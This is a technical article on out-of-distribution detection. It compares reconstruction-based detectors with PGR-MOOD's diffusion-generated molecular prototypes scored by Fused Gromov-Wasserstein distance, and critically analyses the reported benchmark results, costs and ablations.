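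The problem remains when reconstruction takes many small steps. The result then lands on one of the sheets instead of between them, but under very heavy noise each sheet is equally likely. The reconstruction of an ID input is correct half the time and 2 away the other half, so its mean squared error is 2. The reconstruction of an OOD input is always 1 away, so its error is 1.

Light noise gives the right order in this example, but it isn't reliable on real images, so Graham and colleagues combined many noise levels.

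### How the detector measures the difference

The choice of error measure can also determine whether OOD images get higher errors than ID images. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, Graham and colleagues' diffusion reconstructions gave an AUROC of 0.402 when scored by pixel differences alone and 0.985 when scored with LPIPS, which compares features. With CelebA's faces as OOD, however, pixel differences did better, with an AUROC of 0.703 against 0.505 for LPIPS.

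Fang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perceptual Distance*, argue that measures of visual similarity are poorly suited to detecting OOD images from their reconstructions. An ID photograph full of unusual detail can differ a lot from its reconstruction, while an OOD image that shares local textures with the ID data may differ very little. They instead compare the features and outputs that the classifier protected by the detector produces for each image and its reconstruction. This requires a trained classifier, which a purely reconstruction-based detector doesn't need.

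### The case for reconstruction

Reconstruction needs only unlabelled ID data, which is often plentiful. It doesn't need examples of OOD inputs or any knowledge of the model it protects.

Reconstruction also makes few assumptions about the shape of the ID data. A detector that measures distance from a single average works best when the data forms one compact cluster. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), which uses diffusion reconstruction to detect unfamiliar states and actions in reinforcement learning, notes that diffusion models can represent data with several separate clusters without explicitly estimating its density. The two-sheet example shows that a model can represent the clusters correctly and still give the wrong score to an input between them, but many real OOD inputs don't lie there.

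Reconstruction works well on many far-OOD pairs. In the benchmark by Javid and colleagues, Graham's detector reached an AUROC of 0.992 with CelebA as ID and SVHN as OOD, and 0.996 with the two swapped. It did much worse on the similar datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, scoring 0.618 with CIFAR-10 as ID and 0.462 with CIFAR-100 as ID. It also did poorly on a dissimilar pair, scoring 0.496 with CIFAR-100 as ID and CelebA as OOD.

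Results in medicine are similarly mixed. Abdi and colleagues warn that reconstruction methods often fail on medical data because models can reconstruct anomalies accurately. Graham and colleagues scored at least 0.993 in every medical test, but their OOD images showed other body parts or came from other kinds of scanner, which are much larger changes than a small lesion. Hanaoka and colleagues cite a benchmark of more than 30 methods on seven medical datasets, in which well-tuned autoencoders were among the most competitive and were especially good at locating abnormal areas.

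In factory inspection, Zhang, Feng and Yang reached an AUROC of 0.997 on MVTec-AD, a standard set of product photographs, by reconstructing features instead of pixels.

### What a replacement needs to get right

A detector that uses less compute must rank OOD inputs above ID inputs to be a good replacement for reconstruction. It doesn't have to reproduce the reconstruction errors, and doing so would also reproduce the cases where they rank ID inputs above OOD inputs. For example, a detector that perfectly matched the scores of the autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 would also have an AUROC of 0.032 on SVHN.

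Prototypes can avoid the reversal in the one-dimensional example. With prototypes at −1 and +1, every ID input has a distance of 0 and every OOD input a distance of 1, without any noise. But a single prototype at 0, the average of the ID data, would give ID inputs a distance of 1 and OOD inputs a distance of 0, the same reversal that the denoiser produces under heavy noise. On full sheets, the bank would need enough prototypes that ID inputs are closer to their nearest prototype than OOD inputs are to theirs.

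## How can prototypes made in advance replace reconstruction?

Prototypes can replace reconstruction if a generative model makes them once, before deployment, and the detector then compares each new input with the stored set. *Optimizing OOD Detection in Molecular Graphs* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to molecules. It starts with a conventional reconstruction detector, GR-MOOD, and replaces the slow reconstruction step with prototypes to get PGR-MOOD (Prototypical Graph Reconstruction for Molecular OOD Detection). Both detectors score a molecule by similarity, so a lower score means the molecule is more likely to be OOD.

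The motivating case is drug screening. A model trained on drugs that stop Gram-negative bacteria from growing may also receive antibiotics that act on Gram-positive bacteria through different mechanisms. A screen can include an enormous number of candidates, and a reconstruction detector has to rebuild every one.

### GR-MOOD, the version that reconstructs

A computer can store a molecule with $n$ atoms as a graph made of two tables. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per atom that lists properties such as its element. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every atom, with a 1 where two atoms share a bond and a 0 elsewhere.

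GR-MOOD adds noise to both tables of a test molecule, and a diffusion model removes it step by step, using one network for the atoms and another for the bonds. Shen and colleagues pre-trained the model on a large collection of compounds and fine-tuned it on the ID molecules. A separate graph neural network, also trained on ID data, then turns the original molecule and its reconstruction into embeddings $z$ and $\hat z$. The score is their cosine similarity:

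$$J(G) = \frac{z \cdot \hat z}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert \hat z \rVert}.$$

Early tests showed that the approach could work, but GR-MOOD needed many denoising steps to produce a useful reconstruction of each molecule. Its scores for ID and OOD molecules also overlapped heavily. Shen and colleagues attribute the overlap partly to substructures that many molecules share, such as benzene rings, which give ID and OOD molecules similar embeddings. Pooling the features of all atoms into one vector probably adds to the problem. If 27 of 30 atoms have the same surroundings in two molecules, the other three may barely change the embedding. *Optimal Transport Graph Neural Networks* raises the same concern about pooling.

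Shen and colleagues also found that the reconstructions tended to follow the test molecule instead of the ID data. A more sensitive similarity measure can't fix this, because if the model has copied an OOD molecule, the molecule and its reconstruction are similar. PGR-MOOD therefore changes both the measure and what the detector compares the molecule with.

### Measuring the distance between two molecules

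Comparing two molecules directly is harder than comparing two images of the same size. The atoms have no natural order, so the same molecule can have many different adjacency matrices, and two molecules may have different numbers of atoms. The Fused Gromov-Wasserstein (FGW) distance, which Vayer, Chapel and colleagues introduced in *Optimal Transport for structured data with application on graphs* (2018), handles both problems by searching for the best way to match the atoms. PGR-MOOD uses this form of it:

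$$\text{FGW}_\alpha(G_1, G_2) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi(\mu_1, \mu_2)} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \Big[ \alpha \big(A_1(i,j) - A_2(k,l)\big)^2 + (1-\alpha) \lVert X_1(i) - X_2(k) \rVert^2 \Big] \, \pi_{ik} \, \pi_{jl}.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two graphs. The indices $i$ and $j$ run over the atoms of $G_1$, and $k$ and $l$ over those of $G_2$.
- $A_1(i,j)$ is the entry for atoms $i$ and $j$ in the adjacency matrix of $G_1$, and $X_1(i)$ is the feature vector of atom $i$. $A_2$ and $X_2$ are the same for $G_2$.
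- $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ give each atom a weight. PGR-MOOD gives every atom in a graph of $n$ atoms the weight $1/n$, so the weights in each graph add up to 1.
- $\pi$ is a coupling, a table that matches the atoms. Its entry $\pi_{ik}$ is the amount of atom $i$'s weight that goes to atom $k$. An atom can split its weight between several others.
- $\Pi(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is the set of all couplings that use up exactly the weight of every atom in both graphs.
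- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much bonds count relative to atom features.

The first term compares pairs of atoms. Matching $i$ with $k$ and $j$ with $l$ adds nothing to this term if the pairs $(i, j)$ and $(k, l)$ are both bonded or both unbonded. The second term compares the features of matched atoms. Both terms use the same coupling, so one that matches features well can still be worse overall if it disrupts the bonds.

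Take two graphs of two carbon atoms each, where only the first pair has a bond. All the features are the same, so the second term is zero. In the first term, the adjacency matrices differ only when $i$ and $j$ are different atoms, which gives two ordered pairs. Each pair has a total weight of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, however the coupling distributes it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the distance is

$$0.5 \times \left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac14\right) = 0.25.$$

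The choice of coupling makes no difference here. It does when the atoms differ. Suppose both graphs show a carbon bonded to an oxygen but list the two atoms in opposite orders, and the features are (1, 0) for carbon and (0, 1) for oxygen. Three possible couplings have these costs:

| Coupling | Bond term before weighting | Feature term before weighting | Cost at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon to carbon, oxygen to oxygen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
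| Half of each atom to each atom | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Carbon to oxygen, oxygen to carbon | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The minimum is 0, so the FGW distance correctly treats the two graphs as the same molecule.

Shen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 because nobody can predict whether an OOD molecule will differ in its bonds or its atoms. But equal weights don't give the two kinds of change equal influence. Removing one bond from a molecule of $n$ atoms changes two entries of the adjacency matrix and adds at most $2\alpha/n^2$ to the distance. With the features above, replacing one atom with an element that the molecule didn't contain adds $2(1-\alpha)/n$. For 20 atoms and $\alpha = 0.5$, removing the bond adds at most 0.0025, while the new element adds 0.05, at least 20 times as much. A detector meant to catch unfamiliar bond patterns in large molecules might need a higher $\alpha$.

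FGW also has no term for bond features. If the adjacency matrix records only whether a bond exists, FGW treats a single bond and a double bond the same. Melo, de Saivre and colleagues (2026) point out the missing term in *Conformal Graph Prediction with Z-Gromov-Wasserstein Distances* and describe an extended distance with a third term for bond features.

### Building one prototype

PGR-MOOD starts from a pre-trained diffusion model and the ID training molecules, which it divides into batches of 128. For each batch, the build runs as follows:

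1. Pick one molecule from the batch at random.
2. Add between 1 and 10 steps of noise to it.
3. Remove the noise step by step, while nudging the graph towards the batch and away from artificial OOD molecules.
4. Store the result as one prototype.

A training set of 12,800 molecules therefore gives 100 prototypes. Building a prototype probably takes fewer steps than GR-MOOD needs, because it starts from a training molecule, which contains nothing OOD for the noise to remove. GR-MOOD starts from an unknown molecule and has to remove enough of it to expose what is unusual.

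The nudging uses two losses. Write $\overline{G}$ for the unfinished prototype. The first loss is its average distance from the ID molecules in the batch, and the second is minus its average distance from the artificial OOD molecules:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{FGW}(G_{\text{in}}, \overline{G})\big]}_{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}}} \; \underbrace{- \, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{FGW}(G_{\text{out}}, \overline{G})\big]}_{\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}}.$$

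At each step, an ordinary diffusion model computes a direction $S_\theta$ in which the noisy graph becomes more probable. PGR-MOOD replaces it with

$$S_\theta - \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}},$$

where the gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Subtracting it moves the graph towards lower loss. Shen and colleagues call this training a prototype generator, but the loss in this formula changes the graph and leaves the network's weights alone.

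The diffusion model matters because the combined loss can keep falling as the prototype moves away from the ID data. For example, in graphs of one atom with a single numerical feature $x$, the ID values might average 1 and the OOD values 3. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the squares cancel and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}$ equals $2x$ plus a constant. This loss keeps falling as $x$ decreases, so a prototype that followed it alone would keep going past the ID average. The direction $S_\theta$ pulls the prototype back towards plausible molecules, and the small number of steps limits how far it can go.

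The ID loss alone doesn't need a diffusion model. Vayer and colleagues had minimised the same kind of average distance to find a barycentre, the graph that lies closest on average to a set of graphs. They used barycentres to sort 40 synthetic graphs into groups, and recovered all four groups correctly. A barycentre has fractional connections, though, so they had to apply a cut-off to turn it back into an ordinary graph. A diffusion model should keep a prototype closer to a real molecule. It is unclear whether this improves detection, because the ablation experiments removed each loss and the FGW distance in turn but always kept the diffusion model. Barycentres, or real molecules picked from the training set, would need less computation and make a useful comparison.

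The loss also doesn't match the final score, because it rewards a prototype for being close to its whole batch on average, while a test molecule only needs to be close to one prototype. If each batch is a random sample of the training set rather than a cluster of similar molecules, the ID loss pulls every prototype towards roughly the same centre. A prototype at that centre can reverse the order of ID and OOD inputs, as in the earlier example with ID values of −1 and +1. In PGR-MOOD, the different starting molecules and the small number of steps help keep the prototypes apart. Clustering the molecules before building the prototypes would address the problem more directly.

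### Making OOD molecules without any OOD data

The second loss needs OOD molecules, and the builder has none. PGR-MOOD makes substitutes by damaging a copy of the diffusion model. It replaces each layer's weights $W$ with

$$W(I + \beta Q),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing when multiplied, $Q$ is a perturbation matrix and $\beta$ sets the strength of the change. The damaged model removes noise slightly wrongly at every step, so the molecules it generates drift away from the data that the original model learned. PGR-MOOD generates them once, before it makes the first prototype, and uses them for all the batches.

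Wang, Ye and colleagues had used the same kind of perturbation in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (2023), and their argument explains why it works. If a layer receives the features $v$, the perturbed layer computes

$$W(I + \beta Q)v = W(v + \beta Q v).$$

The original layer would compute the same output if its input were $v + \beta Q v$, so changing the weights is equivalent to changing the data. In a deep network, the changes can build up from layer to layer. A diffusion model runs its network repeatedly, so they can also build up from step to step.

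Wang and colleagues applied the idea to substitute OOD images they already had for training a classifier. They searched for the perturbation that made those images hardest for the classifier. PGR-MOOD has no such images and instead generates its OOD molecules from the damaged model.

The equation shows that the data changes, but not that the result is a good example of OOD data. If $\beta$ is too small, some of the generated molecules may still be ID, and the loss then pushes prototypes away from data they should represent. If $\beta$ is too large, the molecules may be so distorted that avoiding them is weak evidence that the prototypes will avoid real drugs with an unfamiliar core structure. Without real OOD molecules, a builder can't easily check which has happened. The ID loss doesn't depend on guessing what OOD molecules look like, and in Shen and colleagues' ablations, removing it lowered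 AUROC more than removing the OOD loss did.

### Scoring a new molecule

At test time, PGR-MOOD computes the FGW distance from the new molecule $G$ to every prototype in the bank $P$ and keeps the greatest similarity:

$$J(G) = \max_{\overline{G} \in P} \, \text{sim}(\overline{G}, G).$$

The similarity is based on the inverse of the distance, so the most similar prototype is the nearest one. If similarity is 1 divided by distance, a molecule at distances 0.25, 0.1 and 0.4 from three prototypes has similarities 4, 10 and 2.5, and its score is the highest of these, 10. Another molecule at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 0.625 has a score of 2. A threshold of 5 would accept the first molecule and flag the second. Ranking molecules by minus the smallest distance would give the same AUROC.

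This calculation doesn't use the diffusion model, so a deployed detector doesn't have to load it, and the model's size matters only when making the prototypes. The detector doesn't need GR-MOOD's embedding network either, because FGW works directly on the two tables that describe each molecule. A prototype with 30 atoms and 10 features per atom takes 900 numbers for its adjacency matrix and 300 for its features. At four bytes per number, each prototype takes 4.8 kilobytes, and 100 of them take about half a megabyte.

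Methods before PGR-MOOD already compared graphs with a stored set. *Optimal Transport Graph Neural Networks* compares each input graph with learned abstract prototypes, and *Template based Graph Neural Network with Optimal Transport Distances* (2022) uses FGW distances to template graphs inside a classifier. PGR-MOOD's contribution is to generate the stored graphs with a diffusion model and use the closest one in place of a reconstruction.

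Some later work still runs a diffusion model on every test input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) describes a detector that combines an estimate of each input's likelihood with 18 measurements of its path through the diffusion process. The detector uses the atoms' three-dimensional positions, which PGR-MOOD's two tables leave out. Under PGR-MOOD, two molecules with the same atoms and bonds but different shapes have an FGW distance of zero, so no choice of prototypes can separate them.

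### In what sense is a prototype still a reconstruction?

Each prototype is literally a reconstruction of a training molecule, since the build adds noise to one and removes it again, with some guidance. But it isn't a reconstruction of the test molecule, which doesn't exist yet when the build runs. What depends on the test molecule is the choice of prototype. PGR-MOOD in effect reconstructs $G$ as

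$$\hat G = \arg\min_{\overline{G} \in P} \text{FGW}(G, \overline{G}),$$

the nearest member of the bank, and then measures the error.

A prototype-based detector works like an autoencoder with an extremely tight bottleneck. The encoder outputs only the index of the nearest prototype, and the decoder looks that prototype up. With 100 prototypes, the bottleneck holds less than 7 bits, far too little to copy an arbitrary molecule. Unlike the linear autoencoder, the detector therefore can't rebuild the distant point (1000, 1000) perfectly. If all the prototypes lay between (0, 0) and (10, 10), that point would differ from each of them by at least 990 in both coordinates.

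The drawback is that prototypes are poor reconstructions of ID molecules too. A good diffusion model can rebuild an ID molecule with its own side chains, so most of the remaining error comes from features unfamiliar to the model. The nearest prototype may lack those side chains because it was made from a different molecule. A molecule's distance to the prototype therefore reflects both ordinary variation between ID molecules and real signs of OOD data. The detector works only if the OOD signs have the larger effect, which depends on how well the prototype bank covers the ID data.

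### Each comparison is itself an optimisation

Computing an FGW distance requires a search for the best coupling, whereas comparing two embeddings only requires multiplying their entries and summing the results. Vayer and colleagues' solver starts by spreading every atom's weight evenly over all the atoms of the other graph. It then repeatedly calculates how the cost would change with each entry of the coupling, finds the best coupling for a simplified cost based on those changes, and moves towards that coupling as far as the true cost keeps falling. In the carbon and oxygen example, the even start has a cost of 0.75, and the first move reaches the correct matching, which has a cost of 0.

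The solver takes longer on larger graphs. The sum in the FGW formula has $n^2m^2$ terms for graphs with $n$ and $m$ atoms, but because the differences are squared, the solver can rearrange the sum and calculate the changes in about $n^2m + nm^2$ operations. For two molecules of 30 atoms, that is 54,000 instead of 810,000. The solver repeats this work in every round, and doubling the size of both molecules multiplies the work by eight. Bai, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Fused Partial Gromov-Wasserstein for Structured Objects*, give the total cost of their related solvers as the cost of a round times the number of rounds needed for the search to settle.

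Piening and Beinert found in *A Novel Sliced Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (2025) that computing one FGW distance took an average of 0.03 seconds for graphs of 100 nodes, 0.45 seconds for 1,000 and 178 seconds for 10,000. At 0.03 seconds each, comparing a molecule with 100 prototypes one after another would take 3 seconds, not much less than the 3.62 seconds that a light version of DDPM-OOD took to score an image. Many drug molecules have fewer than 100 atoms, so comparing them should take less time. The comparisons can also run in parallel, because none depends on another.

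Piening and Beinert also propose a faster approximation that avoids the search. It cut the time for 10,000 nodes to about 1.2 seconds, but saved no time at 100 nodes, where it took 0.04 seconds. For molecules, describing the bonds differently might save more time. Melo and colleagues timed FGW on small synthetic graphs and found that it was already 20 times slower at 10 nodes with adjacency matrices, which PGR-MOOD uses, than with the alternatives. One alternative is the Laplacian, a matrix that also records how many connections each node has. When they used it to narrow down a list of candidate graphs, it removed 95.5% of the candidates on average, compared with 95.8% for adjacency matrices. Another alternative, the shortest path between each pair of nodes, removed only 2.2%. The Laplacian's result makes it worth trying in PGR-MOOD, although the task wasn't OOD detection.

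The solver can stop at a coupling that no small change improves, even if it isn't the best one. Any valid coupling gives a distance at least as large as the best coupling does, so this error can only make a molecule look further from a prototype than it is. In PGR-MOOD this would tend to lower scores and could cause false alarms on ID molecules. Piening and Beinert tested how well an approximate FGW solver could recognise pairs of graphs that were identical except for the order of their nodes. Half of the pairs were identical in this sense, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The solver was right 74.6% of the time on 10-node graphs in which every node had three connections and one of two labels. It reached 98.2% on another type of 10-node graph whose nodes had continuous features, which make the right match easier to find.

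A detector could quickly rule out some prototypes by comparing element counts before computing the full distance. Neither term of the FGW formula can be negative, so the distance is at least as large as the smallest possible feature term. If 30% of a molecule's atoms have no counterpart of the same element in a prototype of the same size, the distance is at least 0.3 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and the features used earlier. A detector that has already found another prototype at distance 0.1 can skip this one without running the solver. The check would save little computation in a collection where most molecules have similar proportions of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen.

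### How many inputs repay the build?

Let $B$ be the extra time it takes to build the prototype detector, compared with the reconstruction detector. Training a diffusion model that both need doesn't count, because it cancels out. Let $t_{\text{rec}}$ be the time to score one input by reconstruction and $t_{\text{proto}}$ the time to score it with prototypes. For $N$ inputs, prototypes take less time in total when

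$$B + N \, t_{\text{proto}} < N \, t_{\text{rec}},$$

so the break-even number of inputs is

$$N^* = \frac{B}{t_{\text{rec}} - t_{\text{proto}}},$$

the build cost divided by the saving per input. The formula applies only if scoring with prototypes is faster. If it is and $B$ is zero or negative, prototypes save time from the first input. That can happen with PGR-MOOD, because GR-MOOD has to fine-tune its diffusion model on the ID molecules and PGR-MOOD doesn't.

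Adding prototypes increases both the total build time and the time needed to check each input. In a hypothetical example, reconstruction takes 3 seconds per molecule, each prototype takes 18 seconds to build, and each FGW comparison takes 0.006 seconds. Reconstructing a million molecules would then take 34.7 days.

| Prototypes | Build time | Time per molecule | Saving per molecule | Break-even number | Time for one million molecules |
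|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 minutes | 0.3 s | 2.7 s | 334 | 3.5 days |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 0.6 s | 2.4 s | 750 | 7.0 days |
| 200 | 1 hour | 1.2 s | 1.8 s | 2,000 | 13.9 days |
| 400 | 2 hours | 2.4 s | 0.6 s | 12,000 | 27.9 days |
| 500 | 2.5 hours | 3.0 s | none | never | 34.8 days |

Building the prototypes is a small part of the total in every row. For a large screen, the deciding factor is the number of comparisons per molecule, and at 500 prototypes these take as long as the reconstruction they replace. PGR-MOOD makes one prototype for every 128 training molecules, so its bank grows with the training set. In this example, a training set of 64,000 molecules would give 500 prototypes and remove the whole advantage. With more data than that, the method would need larger batches, a smaller bank or a faster distance measure to save time.

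Building the prototypes also consists largely of FGW comparisons. With 10 denoising steps, each prototype requires 10 × 128 = 1,280 distances to ID molecules, plus those to the artificial OOD molecules. A bank of $I$ prototypes therefore needs $1{,}280 \times I$ ID comparisons to build and $I$ comparisons to score one molecule. For a bank of any size, the ID comparisons in the build take about as much computation as scoring 1,280 molecules.

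Even below the break-even number, prototypes can be worthwhile if someone is waiting for each result, because the build happens before the first molecule arrives. But the builder has to repeat that work whenever the ID data changes enough to need a new bank. A laboratory that rebuilds its bank every month breaks even only if it tests enough molecules that month.

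## What did the experiments on molecules show?

In tests by Shen and colleagues, PGR-MOOD had a higher AUROC than GR-MOOD and six other detectors on all ten datasets, and it scored molecules far faster than GR-MOOD. The ablations suggest that the distance measure explains little of the gain over GR-MOOD. More of the gain probably comes from comparing each molecule with stored ID examples instead of with its own reconstruction.

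### Ten datasets and six baselines

Six of the datasets come from DrugOOD and four from GOOD, two benchmarks that divide collections of molecules into ID and OOD parts. They split the molecules by scaffold (core structure), size (number of atoms), or assay (the laboratory test that produced the data). DrugOOD provides all three splits for each of two measures of drug potency, IC50 and EC50. GOOD provides scaffold and size splits for HIV, a collection of compounds tested against the virus, and PCBA, a collection tested in many assays.

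These splits don't all test the same ability. If a size split uses a simple cut-off, counting atoms would separate ID from OOD molecules perfectly, but Shen and colleagues didn't include an atom count as a baseline. In an assay split, the ID and OOD molecules may differ little, because two laboratories can test similar compounds. PGR-MOOD takes only atoms and bonds as input, so it can detect a new assay only if that assay tested unusual molecules.

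The prototypes came from the ID training molecules, and the tests used separate ID and OOD molecules. Shen and colleagues ran ten random trials and reported averages with 95% confidence intervals. They compared PGR-MOOD with GR-MOOD and these six detectors:

- MSP uses the highest class probability from an ordinary graph classifier.
- GOOD-D, which is not part of the GOOD benchmark, learns by contrasting different views of the same graph and flags graphs whose views are inconsistent.
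- AAGOD learns to amplify the parts of a graph's structure that help to separate ID from OOD graphs.
- GraphDE models how the graphs arose, with a hidden variable that indicates whether a graph is ID or OOD.
- OCGIN and GLocalKD are anomaly detectors for whole graphs.

### Detection accuracy

In the table, "best other" is the best of these six detectors for that dataset and measure. It is GOOD-D in most cases and AAGOD in the rest.

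| Dataset and split | AUROC, PGR-MOOD | AUROC, GR-MOOD | AUROC, best other | FPR95, PGR-MOOD | FPR95, GR-MOOD | FPR95, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC50, scaffold | 0.916 | 0.788 | 0.854 | 19.4% | 25.4% | 21.6% |
| IC50, size | 0.938 | 0.685 | 0.916 | 15.6% | 70.8% | 17.0% |
| IC50, assay | 0.837 | 0.619 | 0.814 | 64.7% | 84.9% | 75.0% |
| EC50, scaffold | 0.875 | 0.712 | 0.825 | 62.8% | 81.8% | 63.2% |
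| EC50, size | 0.977 | 0.738 | 0.925 | 13.8% | 71.0% | 19.2% |
| EC50, assay | 0.867 | 0.602 | 0.746 | 63.7% | 79.1% | 71.8% |
| HIV, scaffold | 0.856 | 0.612 | 0.748 | 66.5% | 87.4% | 76.7% |
| HIV, size | 0.884 | 0.697 | 0.722 | 65.2% | 60.6% | 68.7% |
| PCBA, scaffold | 0.866 | 0.701 | 0.857 | 15.0% | 55.4% | 16.0% |
| PCBA, size | 0.838 | 0.715 | 0.783 | 17.0% | 46.4% | 27.3% |

PGR-MOOD's AUROC averages 0.885, compared with 0.687 for GR-MOOD and 0.819 for the best other detector on each dataset. Shen and colleagues report the lead over the other detectors as a relative improvement of 8.54%, and the difference in AUROC is about 0.067. On four datasets (IC50 size, IC50 assay, EC50 assay and PCBA scaffold), the confidence intervals of PGR-MOOD and the best other detector overlap, so those leads are less certain.

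The lead over GR-MOOD is much larger, but GR-MOOD is a weak example of a reconstruction detector. It had a lower AUROC than the best other detector on every dataset, and its average was slightly below OCGIN's 0.697. Shen and colleagues had judged it promising after early tests on two DrugOOD datasets, where its FPR95 was better than GOOD-D's but its AUROC was worse. GR-MOOD also makes only one reconstruction of each molecule. Graham and colleagues found that, for images, combining many noise levels worked much better than using one, but the molecule experiments did not test an equivalent method. The results therefore show that prototypes beat this version of reconstruction, but leave open whether they would beat a stronger one designed for molecules.

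Some published figures also repeat between datasets in ways that separate experiments would be unlikely to produce. On IC50 size, PGR-MOOD has an AUROC of 93.84 ± 1.53 per cent and an AUPR, a related measure of ranking quality, of 94.85 ± 2.03. On PCBA size, both averages are exactly ten points lower, with the same ± ranges. MSP has identical average AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 on IC50 scaffold and PCBA scaffold. These may be copying errors, but they make an independent rerun more valuable.

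Shen and colleagues also describe the ID and OOD scores in their plots as perfectly separated. Perfect separation would give an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of 0%, and no dataset came close to both.

### How the missed molecules ranked

GR-MOOD did better than PGR-MOOD on one measure, FPR95 on HIV size, accepting 60.56% of the OOD molecules compared with PGR-MOOD's 65.17%. The published 5.17% improvement for that dataset is PGR-MOOD's improvement over GOOD-D, not GR-MOOD.

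AUROC still favours PGR-MOOD on that dataset by a wide margin, 0.884 to 0.697. The two measures together indicate how each detector ranked the OOD molecules it missed. AUROC is the average share of ID molecules that an OOD molecule outranks, meaning that it looks more OOD than they do. At the threshold for FPR95, each flagged OOD molecule outranks at least 95% of the ID molecules. If $m$ is the share of OOD molecules missed and $r$ is the average share of ID molecules that the missed ones outrank, then

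$$\text{AUROC} = (1-m)\,a + m\,r, \qquad 0.95 \le a \le 1 ,$$

where $a$ is the average share that the flagged molecules outrank. Solving for $r$ gives a narrow range in two of these three cases:

| Detector and dataset | OOD molecules missed | ID molecules that the missed ones outrank, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GR-MOOD, HIV size | 61% | 50% to 53% |
| PGR-MOOD, HIV size | 65% | 82% to 85% |
| PGR-MOOD, PCBA scaffold | 15% | 11% to 39% |

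On HIV size, GR-MOOD caught slightly more OOD molecules than PGR-MOOD but ranked those it missed little better than chance. PGR-MOOD ranked the OOD molecules it missed as more suspicious than most ID molecules, so a user who could tolerate more false alarms, such as unnecessary checks on one ID molecule in five, would probably catch many of them.

On PCBA scaffold, by contrast, PGR-MOOD missed only 15% of the OOD molecules, but it scored those as more typical than most ID molecules, so lowering the threshold would catch few of them without also flagging a large share of the ID data. The missed molecules were probably close to a prototype despite having an unfamiliar scaffold, and catching them would require different prototypes or a different distance measure.

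### Time and memory

Shen and colleagues compared how much time and memory PGR-MOOD, GR-MOOD and GOOD-D use on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They show the measurements in a chart, and their text ranks the detectors without giving times or memory sizes.

| Cost | Lowest | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | PGR-MOOD, by a wide margin | GOOD-D and GR-MOOD |
| Test time | GOOD-D | PGR-MOOD slightly slower, GR-MOOD far slower |
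| Memory during testing | PGR-MOOD | GOOD-D and GR-MOOD |

GOOD-D runs one trained network on each molecule instead of comparing it with every prototype, but it has to keep that network in memory.

Using prototypes instead of reconstructing every input saved a lot of time, but GOOD-D, which doesn't use a generative model, was slightly faster at test time. Accuracy is the stronger reason to choose PGR-MOOD over GOOD-D. Its AUROC was only 0.009 higher on PCBA scaffold, but it averaged 0.885 overall, compared with 0.797 for GOOD-D.

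Shen and colleagues attribute PGR-MOOD's short training time to generating only a small set of prototypes, which suggests that they didn't count the time spent training the diffusion model it starts from. That model was trained on QM9, from which they used 113,000 small organic molecules. Leaving out this time is fair in a comparison with GR-MOOD, which needs the same pre-trained model. But GOOD-D doesn't need one, so someone without a suitable diffusion model might find it faster to set up.

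### What produced the improvement?

Shen and colleagues removed three parts of PGR-MOOD in turn: the loss that pulls prototypes towards ID molecules, the loss that pushes them away from artificial OOD molecules, and the FGW distance. The table lists the resulting drops in AUROC. The last column gives PGR-MOOD's average lead over GR-MOOD on the same collection, calculated from the main results.

| Collection | Without the ID loss | Without the OOD loss | Cosine similarity instead of FGW | Lead over GR-MOOD |
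|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugOOD-EC50 | 0.046 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.223 |
| DrugOOD-IC50 | 0.051 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.200 |
| GOOD-HIV | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.216 |
| GOOD-PCBA | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.144 |

With prototypes, replacing FGW with cosine similarity lowered AUROC by only 0.005 to 0.021. This is surprising because Shen and colleagues had blamed cosine similarity for part of GR-MOOD's poor performance. GR-MOOD's main weakness was therefore probably its reconstructions, which tended to resemble the test molecule even when it was OOD.

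Shen and colleagues conclude that FGW matters more than the OOD loss on every dataset and measure, but their figures support this only for AUPR. For AUROC, the OOD loss mattered more on all four collections except PCBA. For FPR95, FGW mattered more on all except EC50.

The FGW test also covers only the final comparison. Both losses still used FGW while the prototypes were being made, so the result doesn't show that FGW is unnecessary at that stage. It does suggest a design that needs less computation, using FGW to build the prototypes and cosine similarity at test time. The detector would have to keep an embedding network in memory, but it wouldn't have to search for the best match between atoms for every prototype.

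Together, the three drops account for between 30% and 63% of the lead over GR-MOOD, depending on the collection. This sum may be misleading because one part can compensate for the loss of another. Removing all three at once would give a clearer answer. Even so, a large part of the gain seems to come from the fixed set of prototypes made from ID molecules, which all the ablated versions share.

If so, real training molecules might work almost as well as generated prototypes. Without the two losses, a prototype is just a training molecule that has gone through at most ten steps of noising and denoising. The diffusion model may not improve it much, because it was trained on QM9, whose molecules have at most nine atoms other than hydrogen, far fewer than most drugs, and PGR-MOOD doesn't fine-tune it on larger ones. Shen and colleagues didn't test a bank of real molecules, so it isn't clear whether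 generating prototypes is worth the computation.

### Two to sixteen prototypes

Shen and colleagues tested 2, 4, 8 and 16 prototypes on two DrugOOD datasets, and accuracy stayed stable. Their rule of one prototype for every 128 training molecules would give 79 prototypes for a training set of 10,000, well above the range they tested.

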